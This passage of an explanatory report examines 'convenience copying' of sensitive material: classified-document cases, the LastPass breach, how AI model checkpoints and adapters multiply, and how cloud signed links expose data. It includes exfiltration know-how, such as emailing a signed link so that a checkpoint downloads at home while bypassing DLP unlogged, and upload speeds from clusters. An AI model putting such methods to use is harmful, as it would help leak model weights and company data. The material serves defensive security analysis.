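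In the 2022 breach of LastPass, a company that makes a password manager, an attacker got into the corporate password vault through an engineer's home computer. Only four engineers had the decryption keys needed to reach the company's cloud storage, and the attacker targeted one of them, according to a LastPass explanation quoted by Computer Weekly. The attacker exploited a flaw in a third-party media program on the computer to install a keylogger, which records what a person types, and captured the master password when the engineer signed in to the vault. The engineer had also passed a multi-factor check, which asks for further proof of identity beyond a password, but this did not keep the attacker out.

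The attacker then exported the vault's entries and shared folders, and SecurityWeek reports that data eventually left the company's cloud storage. According to MakeUseOf, the activity lasted from August 12 to October 26, 2022, and an Amazon monitoring service alerted LastPass to it.

The engineer may not have broken any rule. *LastPass breach update* (2023) asks whether the company had allowed this access, perhaps under a policy that let staff use their own devices, and criticizes LastPass for making the breach sound like the employee's fault. If the access was allowed, this was not convenience copying. The engineer also signed in to a company system, and the published account does not mention any files being taken home.

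The LastPass case is still relevant to convenience copying because a copy would have made the attack easier. The attacker had to wait for the engineer to type a password. Someone who breaks into a computer that already holds the files, such as the home computer of an intelligence employee that held agency files, does not need the employee to do anything more. At an AI laboratory, an attacker could reach the weights through either a saved checkpoint or a saved login to the storage that holds the checkpoints.

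### Personal AI accounts

An employee who pastes work into a personal AI account goes through much the same steps. An engineer has to fix a bug before a release. The company has no approved AI tool, or has one that is slower or needs a manager's permission. The engineer's own chatbot is already open in another tab, and pasting in the code takes a few seconds. After the bug is fixed, the conversation usually stays in the account's history, because the engineer has no more reason to clear it than the analyst had to delete her presentation.

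Pasting is also easier than taking a file home, and harder to reverse. It leaves no visible file on the employee's disk, so it may feel more like asking a question than copying. The material goes to an outside company, which may keep it under terms the employee has never read. After a few months of daily use, neither the engineer nor the employer could say which functions are in the account. Anyone who obtains the login, for example through an infostealer on a home computer, may be able to read the whole history.

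Verizon found in 2025 that 72% of workplace AI users were on non-corporate accounts. According to DomainTools, a further 17% used a corporate email address but without the company's integrated sign-in, so closing an employee's main work login may not close their AI account. On these figures, the employer fully controlled the account of only about one user in nine.

Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) takes the 72% to suggest that employees are circumventing policies that prohibit using generative AI for work. Some probably are, but others may work for employers that have no such policy. Pasting work into a chatbot may be just as risky there, but the employer is responsible for the lack of a policy.

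## Classified work taken home by officials and cleared staff

Officials and cleared staff who take classified work home can go to prison, whereas in most workplaces the worst penalty for taking work home is dismissal. Work is classified when officials formally judge that its disclosure could damage national security. Staff who handle it need a security clearance, receive training and sign agreements that set out the rules, but some still copy it for convenience, including some of the most senior officials. It is impossible to tell from the known cases how many other people the penalties deterred, but official investigators examined those cases far more closely than a company would examine an email sent home.

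### John Deutch's home computers

John Deutch was director of the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. Three days after he left, an information security officer visited his house in Maryland to check a government computer that Deutch wanted to keep. It was labeled for unclassified work only and had a modem connection to the internet. The officer found six files that appeared to be sensitive or classified, concluded that this made the whole machine classified, and stopped looking.

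The CIA's Office of Inspector General later investigated and released an unclassified report in 2000. Specialists had recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments from computers and memory cards that Deutch used at his two homes, in his offices and while traveling. Some were Top Secret, and they included memos to the president.

Deutch had plenty of warning. Technicians had put green labels on his unclassified equipment and purple labels on his classified equipment, and his executive assistant had told him to keep the two kinds of work on separate computers. In August 1995 he attended a briefing on computer attacks. Six months later he told a Senate committee that he was concerned about "the growing ease of penetration" of computer systems, but he went on writing classified memos on machines connected to the internet.

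Deutch told investigators that he had grown used to working only on an unclassified Macintosh in his previous job at the Pentagon, and "fell into the habit" of using the CIA's unclassified computers inappropriately. He said he wrote the most sensitive documents on unclassified machines on purpose, because he feared that CIA officials might read them at night if he used the classified network.

The approved alternative, a classified system at home, was also awkward. Deutch's assistant had one installed in his own home, used it once, found it difficult and slow, and had it removed. CIA OIG thought this experience might have influenced Deutch's decision to do without one. Deutch also liked to have his working data available in several places, and with unclassified computers he could carry it between them on memory cards.

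The Maryland computer had no password. Deutch's wife and another relative used it, and a housekeeper without a security clearance had the code for the house alarm. Deutch had turned down the round-the-clock guard that previous directors accepted. When the officer arrived, the safe was open and empty, and three memory cards holding classified information were in the study or in the computer's card readers.

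The scientist who led the data recovery found "no clear evidence" that anyone had stolen the files, but warned that many more months of analysis might not reveal a theft either. A CIA security chief thought a burglar copying the hard drives was a more likely threat than an attack over the internet. CIA OIG concluded that it remains unknown whether anyone took the information. The Pentagon later decided nobody had compromised the secrets in Deutch's journals. The Los Angeles Times' *Secrets Weren't Compromised in Deutch Case, Pentagon Finds* reports that censors blacked out the part of the Pentagon's report that apparently explained why.

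The Justice Department declined to prosecute in April 1999, and that August the CIA (1999) announced it was suspending Deutch's clearances indefinitely. A second review followed. In May 2000 the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the prosecutor in charge seemed to favor charging him, probably with a misdemeanor. Deutch had agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor when President Bill Clinton pardoned him in January 2001.

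### Hillary Clinton's private server

As secretary of state from 2009 to 2013, Hillary Clinton used a private email address on her own servers for official business. She said in 2015 that she had done so for convenience, because one device was easier to carry than two. That may well be how the arrangement began, but *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey* (Comey, 2016), issued after an FBI investigation, described several servers and numerous mobile devices over her four years in office.

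Clinton's staff and correspondents mostly wrote these emails on the private system or sent them to it, so nobody had to copy files out of a government system. The result was similar to a convenience copy, because government information was stored where the government could not protect it.

Clinton's lawyers had returned about 30,000 emails to the State Department. The agencies that owned the information determined that 110 of them, in 52 chains, contained classified information when they were sent or received. Eight chains contained Top Secret information, 36 Secret and eight Confidential, the lowest level. Agents found three more classified emails among several thousand that the lawyers had not returned. Agencies later classified about 2,000 other emails as Confidential, though they had not been classified when sent.

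Clinton maintained that she had never sent or received material "marked classified" (Fortune, 2016). FBI Director James Comey said that a very small number of the emails were marked, but that people who know or should know that a subject is classified must protect it whether or not it is marked. He called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless". The server had no full-time security staff, which even a commercial email provider would have had.

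The FBI found no direct evidence that anyone had hacked Clinton's email, though Comey thought such evidence would be unlikely to survive. He judged it possible that hostile actors had got into her account, because they had broken into the private accounts of people she regularly wrote to and she had used her own in the territory of sophisticated adversaries. He recommended no charges, and the Justice Department brought none.

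### Nghia Pho's files

Nghia Pho worked as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the part of the National Security Agency (NSA) that collected intelligence from foreign computer networks. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*, he took home Top Secret material, on paper and in digital form, from 2010 to March 2015 and kept it in several places in his house. He had received training in storing classified information and had signed many non-disclosure agreements. In his plea agreement he admitted knowing he had no permission to take the material.

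At his sentencing in 2018, Pho told the judge that he had wanted to work from home and improve his résumé. The Associated Press (2018) reported that he was trying to earn a promotion and quoted him as saying, "I do not betray this country." His account suggests that he had the same motive as an analyst who emails a presentation home, plus some personal ambition. He received 66 months in prison.

It is less clear what happened to the files afterwards. Newspapers reported in 2017 that Russian hackers had obtained an NSA worker's files through antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky on his home computer. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had collected agency hacking tools from a computer in the United States, but said it had deleted them and had not shared them with anyone. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* described Pho's material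 as "likely" part of the code that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016. Pho was caught during the search for the source of those leaks, but this does not prove that he was the source.

The Department of Justice did not mention a theft when it announced the sentence, but the US attorney, Robert Hur, said Pho had compromised some of the country's most closely held types of intelligence and forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. An agency may have to abandon a tool as soon as it can no longer be sure the tool is secret. The government has therefore established that Pho's copying did harm, but it has not publicly established who obtained the copies or how.

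### Boxes of papers and a group chat

Hur later investigated Joe Biden as special counsel. PBS's *Biden 'willfully' disclosed classified materials, but no criminal charges warranted* (2024) reported his finding that Biden had willfully kept and disclosed highly classified material as a private citizen, including documents about military and foreign policy in Afghanistan. Some of it was in boxes in his garage, and Hur found that Biden had shared classified information with his book's ghostwriter. Biden denied sharing it and said he didn't know how the boxes had reached the garage.

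Hur recommended no charges. He thought prosecutors probably could not prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because a jury might see Biden as forgetful and partly because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported, prosecutors could not refute some "innocent explanations" for the records.

In January 2023, after the news about Biden, a lawyer for former vice president Mike Pence searched Pence's home in Indiana and found about a dozen documents with classified markings. The FBI found one more. Pence said he had not known they were there, and the Justice Department closed its inquiry that June without charges. Neither the Biden inquiry nor the Pence inquiry established that the papers had reached an adversary.

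If staff packed Pence's papers by mistake at the end of his term, that was an error, not convenience copying. Anything Biden knowingly kept after leaving office wasn't convenience copying either, because it served no government task. The two cases are more useful for showing how investigators treat people who return classified material.

The Signal chat of March 2025 is closer to convenience copying. Senior officials used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss a planned attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, and one of them accidentally added a journalist to the group. The Defense Department's Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2025) found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent details of the strikes to the chat from his personal phone about two hours before they began. Hegseth denied sharing classified information. Investigators noted that he had the authority to declassify it, but found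 that he had broken department policy on personal devices and unapproved messaging apps.

Officials added the journalist by mistake, but they had chosen to move the discussion to Signal. The same mistake could have done much less damage on a government system that admits only cleared users. Investigators concluded that the messages created a risk to personnel and the mission. They did not find that the Houthis had learned of the plan, and the journalist published the details only after the attack.

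Eight officials told investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which members allegedly discussed official business, News From The States reported. The Defense Department's Inspector General made no recommendation about Signal in the main report, but pointed out in a companion report that department policy specifically rules out convenience as a reason for using unapproved messaging systems. DefenseScoop reported that the office also urged the department to provide approved tools that meet staff needs.

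### How prosecutors separate careless from criminal handling

Comey said that every past prosecution he could find involved some combination of clearly intentional and willful mishandling, so much material that it suggested intentional misconduct, signs of disloyalty to the United States, and efforts to obstruct justice. He saw none of these in Clinton's case.

The law is stricter than this practice. One federal statute makes it a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to let defense information leave its proper place through "gross negligence", and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. It is hard to say how extreme carelessness differs from gross negligence. The FBI argued that nobody had brought a case on such facts before, so the line depends on prosecutors' past choices as well as the wording of the law.

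Donald Trump's case is usually cited as a contrast. The FBI searched his Florida estate, Mar-a-Lago, in August 2022. According to WDEF's *Special counsel finds Biden “willfully” disclosed classified documents*, investigators gathered more than 300 documents with classified markings, and prosecutors charged him with illegally keeping 32 of them. They also accused him of obstructing the government's efforts to recover the documents. Trump pleaded not guilty to all 40 counts. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case before trial, ruling that the special counsel's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department dropped its appeal against him after he won that year's election.

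Hur explained why he saw Biden's case as different from Trump's. Biden sat for an interview and cooperated. The ABA Journal's *Special counsel* quotes Hur's view that Trump, given several chances to return the documents and avoid prosecution, "allegedly did the opposite".

| Case | Knowing breach of the rules | Amount | Obstruction | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutch | Yes, according to CIA OIG | 42 documents, 32 fragments | No charge, though he deleted files after the discovery | Pardoned before any conviction |
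| Clinton | No clear evidence of intent | 113 emails | None found | No charges |
| Pho | Yes, admitted | "Massive troves" over five years | None alleged | 66 months in prison |
| Biden | Some evidence, not enough to convict | Boxes of papers and other records | None found; cooperated | No charges |
| Pence | None found | About a dozen documents | None found; cooperated | No charges |
| Trump | Alleged; denied | More than 300 marked documents | Alleged; denied | Dismissed before trial |

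Pho's case is the most relevant one for people who copy files for convenience. Prosecutors did not accuse him of disloyalty or obstruction, so a knowing breach involving a very large quantity of material was enough to prosecute him. "Willful" here means that he knew he was breaking the rule, whether or not he meant to harm anyone. Most convenience copiers also know the rule, so an innocent motive would only help show that they were loyal.

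Deutch's conduct after the discovery is harder to judge. He kept four memory cards for six days, and specialists later found that someone had erased 1,083 items from one and reformatted another during that time. Deutch said he had reviewed the cards to delete personal information. This may be true, since the cards did hold personal files, but someone trying to hide evidence could give the same explanation. The deletions also made part of the record harder to recover.

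### Do senior people get more lenient treatment?

Critics argue that Pho went to prison while more powerful people kept their freedom. The Department of Justice's *Former NGA Employee Sentenced for Taking Classified Information* reports that Mohan Nirala of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was also sentenced to prison, for 12 months and a day, for willfully keeping defense information.

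The best evidence for the complaint is a CIA case. In November 1996, a month before the discovery at Deutch's house, the agency determined that another senior official had been writing classified documents on a home computer and a laptop that he also used to browse the internet. The CIA reported the case to the Justice Department the following month, then demoted the official by one grade, suspended him without pay for 30 working days and gave him a two-year letter of reprimand.

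The CIA did not report Deutch's case to the Justice Department for 15 months. It did not interview him during its first investigation, and it renewed his consulting contract twice, leaving him with a Top Secret clearance. The agency's deputy director for administration thought Deutch should be counseled discreetly, without offending his ego, but never had the chance to do so. The CIA's inspector general concluded that the agency had not held Deutch to the standards it applied to other employees' access to secrets.

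Two of Deutch's appointees, the CIA's executive director and general counsel, had helped manage the first inquiry. According to CIA OIG, their involvement delayed it, though both denied interfering. Officials pointed out that Deutch had already left, so the CIA could no longer demote or suspend him. The agency could still take away his clearance, but did not do so until more than two and a half years after the discovery.

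The defense of the Clinton decision is stronger. The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed it in 2018 and found no evidence that bias had affected the prosecutors' conclusions. The Benton Institute's *Comey Cited as ‘Insubordinate,’ but Report Finds No Bias* quotes the finding that those conclusions rested on "facts, the law, and past department practice". Pho's case also differed in ways unrelated to rank, since he took home large amounts of Top Secret material for almost five years and admitted he knew it was wrong. Comey added that people who do what Clinton did often face security or administrative penalties, even when they aren't prosecuted.

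Past practice is only a partial guide, though, because following precedent would repeat any undue leniency toward senior people. Hur observed that Trump was the only former president or vice president the Justice Department had ever prosecuted for mishandling classified documents from his own administration. The others may have done nothing comparable, or prosecutors may have long been reluctant to charge people at that level.

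Comparing famous people who escaped charges with unknown people who went to prison also exaggerates the gap, because the news will cover a cabinet member who is reprimanded for taking one document home but not a junior employee. A fair test would compare everyone found with similar material at home, by rank, but these official reports contain no such figures. The CIA's two cases from 1996 come closest, and they support the complaint, but both men were senior and the one who was punished did not go to prison either.

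### How far this applies to AI companies

Classification law does not protect an AI company's ordinary model weights. An employee who breaks the company's rules about them may be fired or sued, and may be prosecuted for stealing a trade secret. But the main US criminal law on trade secrets generally requires that the person intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and either intend to injure the owner or know that the act will. A researcher who copies a checkpoint home to finish an experiment for the company has no such intent. If the checkpoint were classified, knowingly keeping it at home could be a crime whatever the reason. Some AI companies also do classified work for governments, and classification law covers how their cleared staff handle that material.

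The lesson about deterrence applies better to laboratories. Pho took classified material home for almost five years despite the threat of prison, and Deutch continued after a briefing on the exact danger he was creating. A laboratory can threaten its staff with only much milder penalties, so relying on a signed policy and annual training would be unwise.

A laboratory has one technical advantage, which is that a 140-gigabyte checkpoint is too large to retype. Any copy has to pass through a network connection or a drive that the laboratory may be able to control. Deutch, by contrast, could type a secret into the wrong computer from memory, and no control on the classified network would have detected it.

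Recovering a copy is harder for a private laboratory than for a government. The CIA took seven weeks to get all of Deutch's memory cards to its investigators, even though the computers in his homes belonged to the government. A laboratory does not own its researchers' personal laptops, so it relies more on people admitting to copies. It therefore has good reason to do as prosecutors do and treat people who return material promptly differently from those who hide it.

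Volume is the factor that applies least well to AI researchers. Prosecutors can infer intent from thousands of pages because people are unlikely to take that much home by accident. But a researcher can copy a whole checkpoint with one command, so the amount copied is weak evidence of intent.

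## How copies of a model checkpoint multiply

A researcher can copy a checkpoint with one command because AI laboratories build their systems to copy checkpoints routinely. Training software saves the model every few minutes or hours, and storage software, test teams and release engineers then make more copies. These copies are approved, so they are not convenience copies, but an employee could take any of them home or a thief could find one. Many also remain in storage after the work that needed them is finished.

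### Size and copying time

The size of a model file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bytes per weight. The 140 GB checkpoint in the earlier examples has 70 billion weights of two bytes (16 bits) each. Engineers can compress it by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte (4 bits) per weight, the same model takes up 35 GB and usually performs slightly worse.

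A checkpoint saved for resuming training is much larger. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for each weight to decide how to adjust it next. Storing the weight and both averages at 32 bits takes 12 bytes, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of about 840 GB for 70 billion weights. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives 980 GB for a model of the same size. The 140 GB difference equals the size of another 16-bit copy of the weights, though the survey does not break down its figure.

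The table shows how long each file takes to copy at one gigabit per second, the speed of a typical office network.

| What the file holds | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights | Copying time | 1 trillion weights | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights and training state | 12 | 840 GB | About 2 hours | 12 TB | 27 hours |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
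| 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 500 GB | 67 minutes |

Running the model does not require the training state, so anyone with access to the 840 GB file can extract the weights, convert them to 16 bits and copy a file one-sixth the size.

### Saves during training

The training software makes the first copies. A long run uses hundreds or thousands of processors, some of which will fail. Frequent saves reduce the work lost in a failure, but each one briefly interrupts training. Engineers balance lost work against interruptions with a standard formula. If a save takes time δ and the average time between failures is M, the best interval between saves is √(2δM).

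In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, a company that makes software for AI computing clusters, analyzed 55 days of work on a model with 102 billion weights. A save took about 18 seconds and failures were about 56 hours apart, so the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes. For most of the run, the engineers saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, used an equivalent formula and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

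The formula counts only lost computing time, not the risk that someone might steal an additional file, so it always favors frequent saving when saving is quick.

Engineers decide separately how many checkpoints to keep. Lablup detected 523 saves from bursts of writing to shared storage. Each was about 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per weight, close to the 12 in the calculation above. Together they would fill about 677 TB, but the storage in use grew by only about 510 TB. If nothing else on the system changed much, the engineers kept nearly 400 of the saves. The storage was only 43% full at the end of the period, so they had little reason to delete more.

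DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster typically saved checkpoints every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). Over 55 days, that would produce 15,840 checkpoints, which at 1.3 TB each would need about 20,000 TB, nine times the capacity of the storage that Lablup studied. An operator who saves this often has to delete almost every checkpoint, and may end up with fewer copies than one who saves every two hours.

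Software settings usually control the deletion of checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, recommends keeping only the last two. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* documents a training tool that keeps every intermediate checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. One setting can therefore determine whether a run leaves two checkpoints or several hundred.

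### Backups and temporary storage

Storing checkpoints only on the training machines is risky. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes how a small team building a Tamil language model lost the final checkpoint of its first model when the rented machine shut itself down before anyone had copied the file. The team had to repeat the last 4,221 training steps. For its next model, the team copied each 33 GB checkpoint to a desktop computer every two hours and ran tests there. This was a sensible precaution for a team that planned to publish its model anyway, but at a company with a secret model, the same habit would put a series of complete checkpoints on a desktop computer.

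Larger organizations automate this copying. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, advises developers to save often and push checkpoints to remote storage. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes an option that writes each checkpoint to fast local storage, then uploads it in the background, so every save exists in at least two places for a while. Storage systems can also move files automatically. Hugging Face used network storage that sent inactive files to a remote service as the storage filled up.

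Some copies are accidental. Engineers often run training software in a container, a sealed environment with its own file system. According to *What Broke & Why*, a folder in a container can look like shared storage when it is on the machine's own disk. In one example, a 152 GB download appears to succeed, but the file is missing from the next container. An engineer who assumes the download failed will probably start another one, and the first file stays on the disk until someone deletes it.

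Many clusters also have "scratch" storage, a fast area for temporary files that administrators clear regularly. Published rules come mostly from academic computing centers, and they vary widely:

- TACC's *Scratch File System Purge Policy*, from a center at the University of Texas, allows deletion after 10 days without access.
- Purdue RCAC's *Scratch File Purging*, from Purdue University, sets the limit at 60 days on most clusters and 30 on one.
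- NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch*, from a US Department of Energy computing center, sets it at eight weeks.
- NeSI's *Autodeletion of Scratch Filesystem*, from New Zealand's research computing service, sets it at 90 days, with two weeks' notice.

The deletion deadline for a temporary file generally restarts when someone uses it, so a checkpoint that a researcher loads every week never expires. Unused files may also survive, because NERSC starts deleting only when its storage is nearly full enough to cause problems. Even a strict rule covers only one file system, so it doesn't apply to the backups of important files that the centers tell users to keep elsewhere.

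Purging unused files can encourage convenience copying. If a system deletes files after 10 days without use, a researcher who takes two weeks off has to store a checkpoint elsewhere or risk losing it. TACC prohibits changing a file's access time to avoid deletion, and NERSC may suspend users who repeatedly try to get around its purges. If the approved archive is full or slow, a private cloud folder is the easy alternative.

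### Copies for testing, fine-tuning and research

Test teams need checkpoints long before training ends. Hugging Face compared intermediate versions of its SmolLM3 model with those of an earlier model and noticed that the new one was improving too slowly. The comparison exposed a software bug and was possible only because the company had kept the old checkpoints. The company also used a mid-run checkpoint as the starting point for several short experiments with different training data. Each experiment can produce a modified model of the same size.

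Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, creates more copies. Kumaresan and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints in their final fine-tuning run, one every 50 steps over 1,029 steps. They compared ten of these and released the one from step 700. They also had checkpoints from earlier fine-tuning runs that they had rejected. The released checkpoint is easy to identify afterwards, but someone still has to decide that the others are no longer useful.

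Researchers have good scientific reasons not to delete checkpoints. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes how the developers of a speech recognizer for Dholuo, a Kenyan language, released the model exported at the end of the training run. They also put the checkpoint with the best test results into a preservation package as separate evidence. This helps others check the work, but it also means a second complete model exists.

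Research on how models learn may require a long series of checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 checkpoints from the Pythia model family and 42 from OLMo 3. The developers of both families have published these models, so the copies harmed nobody. A laboratory that ran the same study on 27 checkpoints of a secret model with 70 billion weights would need almost 4 TB of files at 16 bits per weight.

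Researchers don't always need their own copies, because software can load a checkpoint from shared storage straight into a processor's memory without creating another file on disk. A RAND (2024) report on protecting model weights found that most uses do not require unrestricted permission to read the full weights. But a private copy loads faster, and colleagues can't delete or change it.

### Compressed versions, adapters and other derivatives

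Preparing a model for release produces several kinds of derivatives, which are models or files made from a checkpoint. Engineers may make 8-bit and 4-bit compressed versions and copy them to each data center that will serve customers. If a cloud company also hosts the model, it stores copies too, and the developer must rely on it to delete them. These copies normally last until the developer retires the model.

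A compressed version of a model can run without the original weights, although compression permanently removes some of the weights' precision. Kumaresan and colleagues published an 8-bit version of their 2.5-billion-weight model as a 2.69 GB file that runs on a computer without a specialized processor. Copying the file would take about 22 seconds at one gigabit per second.

A fine-tuned model is a complete model, about as large as the one it came from, and it may be worth more to a competitor because of its additional training. A checkpoint from before the final rounds of training is less polished, but it may lack the refusals that the developer added later, so it can be riskier than the released model if a malicious person obtains it.

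An adapter is much smaller than a full checkpoint because it stores only a correction to an existing model. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each table unchanged and learns two narrow tables whose product is the correction. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million weights. If the narrow tables are 16 numbers wide, together they have 2 × 8,192 × 16 weights, or about 262,000, which is 0.4% of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model would take up roughly half a gigabyte. An adapter's actual size depends on the width of the narrow tables and how many of the large tables it corrects.

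An adapter cannot answer questions without its base model, though the shape of its tables may reveal something about the base model's design. Anyone who has both gets everything that the fine-tuning added, so the risk depends on who can get the base. Kumaresan and colleagues also made an adapter for Gemma 4 E4B-it, a Google model that anyone can download. If a company builds its product this way and keeps the adapter secret, an employee who emails the adapter home has sent out nearly everything that sets the product apart.

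In a large training run, each machine usually saves only its own part of the model, and one part is of little use without the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes incremental saves of 5 to 20 GB for a 70-billion-weight model. These store only what has changed since an earlier full save, so a holder would need that save too.

### Which copies an employee could take home

RAND notes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, can take up terabytes, and expects their size to make unauthorized copying easier to detect or prevent. Their size also removes much of the motive for a convenience copy, because a researcher who took one home couldn't run it on an ordinary computer. Even at 4 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model in the table takes up 500 GB, far more than the memory of such a computer.

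Small models, compressed versions of medium-sized ones and adapters are small enough to copy easily to personal storage. A 70-billion-weight model compressed to 35 GB fits on a cheap memory stick and could run on a powerful desktop computer. An adapter fits in the free storage of some cloud folders, and an employee who already has the base model at home can use the adapter immediately.

The copying times in the table also assume a slow connection. A machine in a data center may have one ten times as fast, and could send a 2 TB checkpoint to a personal cloud account in under half an hour unless the laboratory limits outgoing traffic. The researcher could then rent processors from the same cloud company to run the model. A checkpoint's size therefore makes it hard to copy to laptops and portable drives, but does little to prevent an upload from the cluster.

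### How much risk each copy adds

The next table counts the copies of an invented model. The numbers are illustrative, but most of the steps match practices described above.

| Copies | Who makes them | What normally deletes them | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One save a day from a 50-day run | Training software | A retention setting, if someone turns it on | 50 |
| Backups of those saves | Storage software | An archive policy or an engineer | 50 |
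| Saves from fine-tuning | Fine-tuning team | A retention setting or the team | 20 |
| Candidates for testing | Test team | A scratch purge or the end of the tests | 10 |
| Checkpoints for research on how the model learns | Researchers | A scratch purge, once nobody uses them | 27 |
| Compressed versions | Release engineers | Replacement by a newer version | 4 |
| Copies at the company's and partners' data centers | Release engineers and partners | Retirement of the model | 10 |
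| Adapters | Product and research teams | The team that made them | 20 |
| Files on workstations and laptops | Individual employees | The employee | 9 |
| Total | | | 200 |

If each copy has a 0.1% chance per year of reaching someone who should not have it, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* copies is compromised in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. This is 2% for 20 copies and 18% for 200. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, as no published data supports a particular figure.

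The chances are not independent. Many of the copies may be on the same storage system, where one stolen administrator login would expose them all. If all 200 were equally exposed and always stolen together, the yearly chance of theft would be only 0.1%, but a single theft would include every version of the model. The true figure for copies with a 0.1% rate is therefore between 0.1% and 18%, depending on how much protection they share.

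The rate will also differ between copies. Suppose the nine files on workstations and laptops each have a 2% chance of compromise, while the other 191 share one well-guarded system with a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one copy is compromised is then about 17%, nearly the same as before, but almost all of it comes from the nine files. Deleting 180 of the guarded copies would leave the total unchanged, whereas deleting the nine would reduce it to 0.1%. On these assumptions, a laboratory should look for stray copies first, which is hard without a registry of where its copies are.

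The risk also depends on how long the copies exist. If all 200 copies were independent but each lasted only eight weeks, the chance of a compromise would be about 3% instead of 18%. Computing centers adopt purge rules to free up space, but the rules also reduce this risk, as long as nobody makes another copy before the file expires.

The model also assigns every copy the same value, but a save from the first day of training is nearly worthless to a thief, and an adapter without its base may be too. Additional copies also protect a laboratory from losing its work, though this benefit shrinks quickly. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing everything would be one in 10,000 with two copies and one in a million with three. A few backups are well worth the added security risk, but a hundredth copy adds almost no protection.

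### What AI laboratories have disclosed

The leading AI companies do not appear to have published how many copies of their models they keep, how long they keep them or how many employees can read them. In 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", which held the weights of the company's Claude model and was about a terabyte. A company that serves a model to customers has to load the weights on many machines, so his phrase does not mean that only one copy existed.

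RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and listed "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights. It generally included a method only if it found a real case of its use or most of the experts who commented thought it likely. Security specialists evidently take stray copies seriously, but the list does not show how many a typical laboratory has.

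Lablup's storage figures are the closest public substitute. They show that one project probably kept hundreds of checkpoints, but they come from a group of five organizations in South Korea and cover only shared storage, so they do not show whether anyone made private copies.

In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. Other organizations could use the most capable models only through OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI did not say how many copies either company held, and it may have added partners since. VentureBeat reported that Meta had promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to staff "whose job function requires" it, without giving the number of staff.

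## Sharing links that expose AI research data

A researcher can share a checkpoint without copying it by sending a link to the storage that holds it. Cloud storage services let users make signed links, web addresses that include permission to read or change stored files. A signed link is at most a few hundred characters long and normally works for anyone who has it.

### How a signed link works

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, calls its version a shared access signature (SAS). Microsoft's *Discover shared access signatures* explains an example field by field. The main fields are:

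| Field | What it controls | In Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| sp | Permissions | Read only; the letters "acdlrw" would grant every available right |
| st | Start of access | 11:42 on January 20, 2020 |
| se | End of access | 19:42 the same day |
| sr | Kind of storage | One file (a "blob") |
| sig | Signature | A long string of characters |

The signature is the result of a calculation on the other fields, using a secret key:

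signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, fields)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can compute without the key. When someone opens the link, the server repeats the calculation and compares the two results. If the holder has changed the end date or turned "read" into "write", the results differ and the server refuses. The calculation does not take into account who opens the link, so a stranger who finds it gets the same access as the intended colleague.

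The person who creates a link chooses its settings. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the most popular kind of link, the account SAS, can cover a whole storage account, allow anything from reading to full control, and last indefinitely. A link with the widest settings gives essentially the same access as the account's secret key.

These links are useful to researchers because outside collaborators often have no login for the company's systems, and arranging one can take days. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* notes that the links also let people get content directly from storage, without going through another service. A link in a script also works on a rented machine where nobody has signed in.

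A researcher could also use a signed link for convenience copying. Instead of moving a 140 GB checkpoint, they could email the link to a personal account and open it at home. The email would be small, and the checkpoint would download directly from the cloud to the home computer, bypassing the work laptop, where DLP software might have noticed the transfer.

The security team may not know that the link exists. Wiz says the user's browser fetches the account key and signs the link on the user's machine, so Azure records no event and keeps no list of links, and the storage account still looks private. Administrators can log the use of links, but they have to turn logging on for each account and pay according to its traffic, and the logs don't show links that nobody has used. Wiz also cites a Microsoft report that intruders have made their own signed links to keep their access to storage they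 had broken into.

### The Microsoft exposure

Microsoft's AI research division had a public GitHub repository that offered code and models for image recognition. In July 2020, someone added a signed link for downloading the models. Wiz later found that the link gave full control over the entire storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data.

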